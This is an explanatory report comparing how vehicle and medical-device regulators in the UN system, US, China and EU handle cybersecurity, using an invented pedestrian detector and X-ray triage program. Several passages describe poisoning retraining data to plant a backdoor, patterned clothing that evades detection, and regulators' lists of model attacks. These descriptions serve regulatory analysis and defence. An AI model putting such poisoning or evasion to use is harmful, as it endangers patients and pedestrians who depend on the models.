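UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 as the closest standard. As with Regulation 155, the carmaker needs a certificate for a management system, in this case one covering how it prepares and distributes updates. It must protect updates against tampering, keep track of the software versions in its cars, and check whether an update affects a function that an authority has approved. If an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

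For the pedestrian detector, these rules protect the delivery of new models to the car. Like signed updates on the warehouse robot, they do not detect poisoned training data or make the model harder to fool.

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating these vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system.

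There are two parallel sets of rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first is UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and certain light vehicles. The second is a global technical regulation, described in AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. Such regulations give countries that do not use UN approvals, including the United States, a common text for their national rules.

Regulation 155 covers all the vehicle categories in Regulation 185. In a country that applies both, a driverless car therefore needs a security approval whatever Regulation 185 itself requires. An older UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, makes the link explicit, because the manufacturer complies with Regulation 155 to show that the system is protected against attacks.

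The safety case could matter more than this separate approval. If Bloomfield and colleagues are right that a safety case is incomplete unless it considers attackers, the manufacturer of a driverless car has to explain there why a pedestrian's patterned jacket would not lead to a collision. If the detector misses the pedestrian, there is no driver to see them and brake. Authorities have little experience with this question so far. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* forecasts a wave of applications within one to two years and describes international cybersecurity compliance as a further step that the new rules prepare for.

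### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of type approval. Carmakers declare that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, intervenes if it finds a breach or a safety defect. For security, NHTSA has relied on voluntary best practices, which it revised in 2022, and on its power to act on defects. The Fiat Chrysler recall followed this pattern. The invented car could therefore go on sale without any official reading its security risk assessment, but NHTSA could seek a recall if someone found that strangers could disable its brakes.

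This approach lets carmakers choose their own methods and spares them the cost of an approval. Its weakness is that the authority usually acts only after someone has found a flaw in cars already on the road.

China has gone further than UNECE in prescribing technical detail. Its mandatory standard GB 44495-2024 has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026, and types that already had approval have until 2028. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it also sets technical requirements for external connections, communications, software updates and data, and specifies how to test them. Carmakers therefore know more precisely what testers will do, and different testers are more likely to reach the same result. However, attackers can also read the standard and look for gaps. The technical requirements are much better suited to defending against attacks on the car's connections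 and data, such as a forged update, than attacks on its perception, such as a patterned jacket that keeps the car from detecting the wearer.

### Section 524B and the triage program

For medical devices, the US Congress wrote security requirements into statute. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since 29 March 2023 to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's current guidance, counts a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the manufacturer never intended it to be connected. The triage program, which receives its X-rays over the hospital network, clearly qualifies.

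The law requires three things from the manufacturer:

- a plan to monitor and fix vulnerabilities after the sale
- processes that give a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of all the software components in the device

The guidance explains how to meet these requirements. It is not binding, so a manufacturer can choose another method that satisfies the law. The February 2026 version replaced one from June 2025. RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*, an article from an association of regulatory specialists, reports that some of the revisions align the guidance with a new quality management rule.

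The triage program's manufacturer might take the common route known as a 510(k), in which it shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In that case, the FDA recommends that it submit a threat model, a security risk assessment, diagrams of the system's connections and test reports, in addition to the documents the law requires. One of the diagrams should cover attacks that could harm many patients at once. For example, if an attacker made all the bedside monitors in a hospital restart together, the hospital would have too few staff to watch every patient.

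The FDA recommends that a device's threat model assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or repeat messages. The IEC's guide for industry assumes almost the opposite, a protected "security environment". The FDA's assumption suits a product sold to hundreds of hospitals, since some of them will have poor security.

The FDA holds that no one can estimate the probability of an attack from historical data or modelling, and recommends that manufacturers assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. It therefore wants a separate security risk assessment alongside the safety risk assessment, with a defined method for transferring results from one to the other.

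A rare software error shows why the separation matters. Suppose the triage program examines 200 X-rays a day, two of which show a collapsed lung, and a bug makes it skip one image in 10,000. By chance, the bug would affect a patient with a collapsed lung about once in 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, which a safety engineer might accept. But an attacker who works out which unusual entry in the image file triggers the bug, and who can add that entry to files on the network, could make the program skip both patients every day. The FDA describes this problem in general terms and asks manufacturers to reassess known errors with an attacker in mind.

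The manufacturer does the testing or hires someone to do it. The FDA recommends several kinds of test, including penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and automated tests with malformed input. The reports should state how independent the testers were from the developers, and the manufacturer should submit any external tester's original report instead of a summary. FDA staff then review these documents.

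According to *FDA cybersecurity guidance*, a page by the security company Blue Goat Cyber, the FDA can put an application on hold at the first technical check if the application lacks the legally required information, and can refuse it for a more serious weakness. The FDA's hypothetical example is nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate data, the FDA would probably find the software not equivalent to the older product, because nurses depend on accurate alarms.

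### After the program is on sale

If someone discovers a flaw in a component that the triage program uses to open image files, the bill of materials lets the manufacturer and the hospitals find out quickly that the program contains that component. If the vulnerability is unacceptable but under control, the manufacturer must supply a fix as part of a regular update cycle whose length it can justify. For a critical vulnerability that could cause uncontrolled risks, it must supply a fix as soon as possible, outside that cycle. Failing to meet these duties is an offence under the act.

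The law does not set a number of days for correcting vulnerabilities. The FDA asks manufacturers to record what share of vulnerabilities they have corrected, how long each correction took to make, and how long it then took to reach devices in use. The last figure matters because a correction does not protect patients until the hospital installs it. If these figures became public, they would be among the best evidence of whether the rules work.

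Retraining is a weak point in this system. The FDA recommends much shorter documentation for changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of its examples is an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connections as they were. This makes sense for a conventional formula. But a manufacturer that retrains the triage model on X-rays from 50 new hospitals changes only the model's internal numbers, so it might use the shorter documentation even though a poisoned image from one of those hospitals could have planted a backdoor. The FDA's wording is cautious, and its reviewers still consider known concerns about the device, but it would be sensible to treat new training data as a change that may affect security.

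### Threats to AI in a draft

A separate document deals with AI in more detail. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which the agency published as a draft on 7 January 2025, covers the whole life of such products. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by a law firm, lists the threats it names:

- data poisoning
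- model inversion and stealing, in which an attacker reconstructs training data or copies the model
- model evasion
- data leakage
- exploitation of overfitting, in which a model has learned its training images too closely
- manipulation of a model's bias
- performance drift

Performance drift can occur without an attacker. For example, a model may become less accurate when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Drift still belongs on the list because a gradual decline looks much the same whether a new machine or data tampering caused it, so the manufacturer has to investigate both possibilities.

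Parts of the draft that are mainly about accuracy would also help against poisoning. The FDA wants to know which hospitals supplied the data, who labelled the images, and how the manufacturer controls versions of the data set. Test images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images, and the developers should have no access to them. Such a test would probably reveal poisoning that had made the triage program worse overall, but not a backdoor.

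The draft does not appear to have become final. In its plan for the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, which has lower priority than the A-list. Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft in a guide that the company reviewed on 22 October 2026. The guide says that the draft's proposals are not current requirements, but also that reviewers now expect manufacturers to address poisoning, evasion and prompt injection. The company has an interest in a strict reading, because manufacturers pay it for help with security. But both statements may be true, because the final guidance of 2026 recommends a threat model and expressly includes devices with AI, and a manufacturer that knows of these threats can hardly leave them out of that model.

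### The European route for medical devices

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation includes security in its general safety and performance requirements. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account. They must also specify the IT security measures that a hospital needs to run the software as intended, and protect devices as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop them working properly. These rules are much shorter than the FDA's guidance and do not mention attacks on models.

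The triage program provides information for diagnosis, so it belongs to class IIa or higher, and an independent body has to take part in assessing it. That body reviews the manufacturer's technical documentation, including its evidence on security, before the program can carry the CE mark. Once the program is on sale, the manufacturer has to collect information about its performance and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. A vulnerability may require corrective action in the hospitals even if it has not harmed anyone.

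Because an independent body takes part in assessing the program, its AI is also high-risk under the AI Act, and Article 15 will apply to it from 2 August 2028. In June 2025, the EU's coordination group for medical devices and its AI Board published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the AI Act and medical device law apply together. The guidance treats them as complementary, so the manufacturer has to comply with both but can combine the documentation.

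In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as the Omnibus later did with machinery. Article 15 would then no longer apply directly to the triage program. Manufacturers would avoid some duplicate work, but unless lawmakers added Article 15's list of attacks to medical device law, European hospitals would lose the only binding text that specifies those attacks.

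### How the routes compare

| | Vehicles under Regulation 155 | US medical devices | EU medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Separate security approval | Security is part of the safety decision | Security is part of the safety requirements |
| Attacks on models | Not named, but "any other relevant risk" counts | Named in a draft | Named in Article 15, from August 2028 |
| Who tests | Carmaker, then the authority on a sample | Manufacturer or testers it hires | Manufacturer, with review by an independent body |

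Treating security as part of safety lets a regulator judge an attack by the harm it could cause. An FDA reviewer can take into account that a radiologist will eventually look at every X-ray, so a successful attack on the triage program delays the diagnosis but does not prevent it. Under Regulation 155, the authority mainly checks whether the carmaker has dealt with attacks. The regulation does link security to safety, since the first possible effect on its list is "Safe operation of vehicle affected". But a carmaker could still receive a security approval and a braking approval from two teams, neither of which had asked whether the car would brake for a pedestrian in a patterned jacket.

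But a separate security approval is harder to neglect. A reviewer who is short of time may spend only an hour on security if it is one item among dozens in a safety file. With a separate approval, a carmaker cannot sell a car that fails on security, however well it performs in crash tests.

The vehicle rules are stronger on testing because they require someone other than the manufacturer to test an actual vehicle. FDA reviewers rely on reports that the manufacturer commissioned, although they ask how independent the testers were. None of the three routes yet sets a minimum result for a learned model under attack, so a tester would have to decide alone whether missing the patterned jacket in 12 of 200 attempts was acceptable.

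### Refusals, withdrawals and recalls

Carmakers have already withdrawn some models because of Regulation 155. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because adapting its older electronics to the rule would have cost too much, and Volkswagen dropped its small Up for similar reasons. These decisions show that carmakers take the rule seriously, but not that the remaining cars are harder to attack. Buyers also lost two models with no known attacks against them.

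Refused applications would be more informative, but few become public. Authorities that refuse an approval under Regulation 155 must inform the other countries that apply it, but need not inform the public. The FDA lists the devices it has cleared but generally not those it has turned down. A manufacturer may also correct its product during the review, in which case the rule has worked without a refusal.

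Security recalls are easy to count, but changes in their number are hard to interpret. The Fiat Chrysler and pacemaker recalls both came before these rules, so they offer a rough starting point for comparison. A rise since then could mean that products had become less secure, or that manufacturers were now monitoring them and finding flaws they would once have missed. A better test would give independent specialists the same time and tools to attack comparable cars from before and after July 2024. It would still miss attacks on the pedestrian detector unless it included someone wearing a jacket patterned to fool it.
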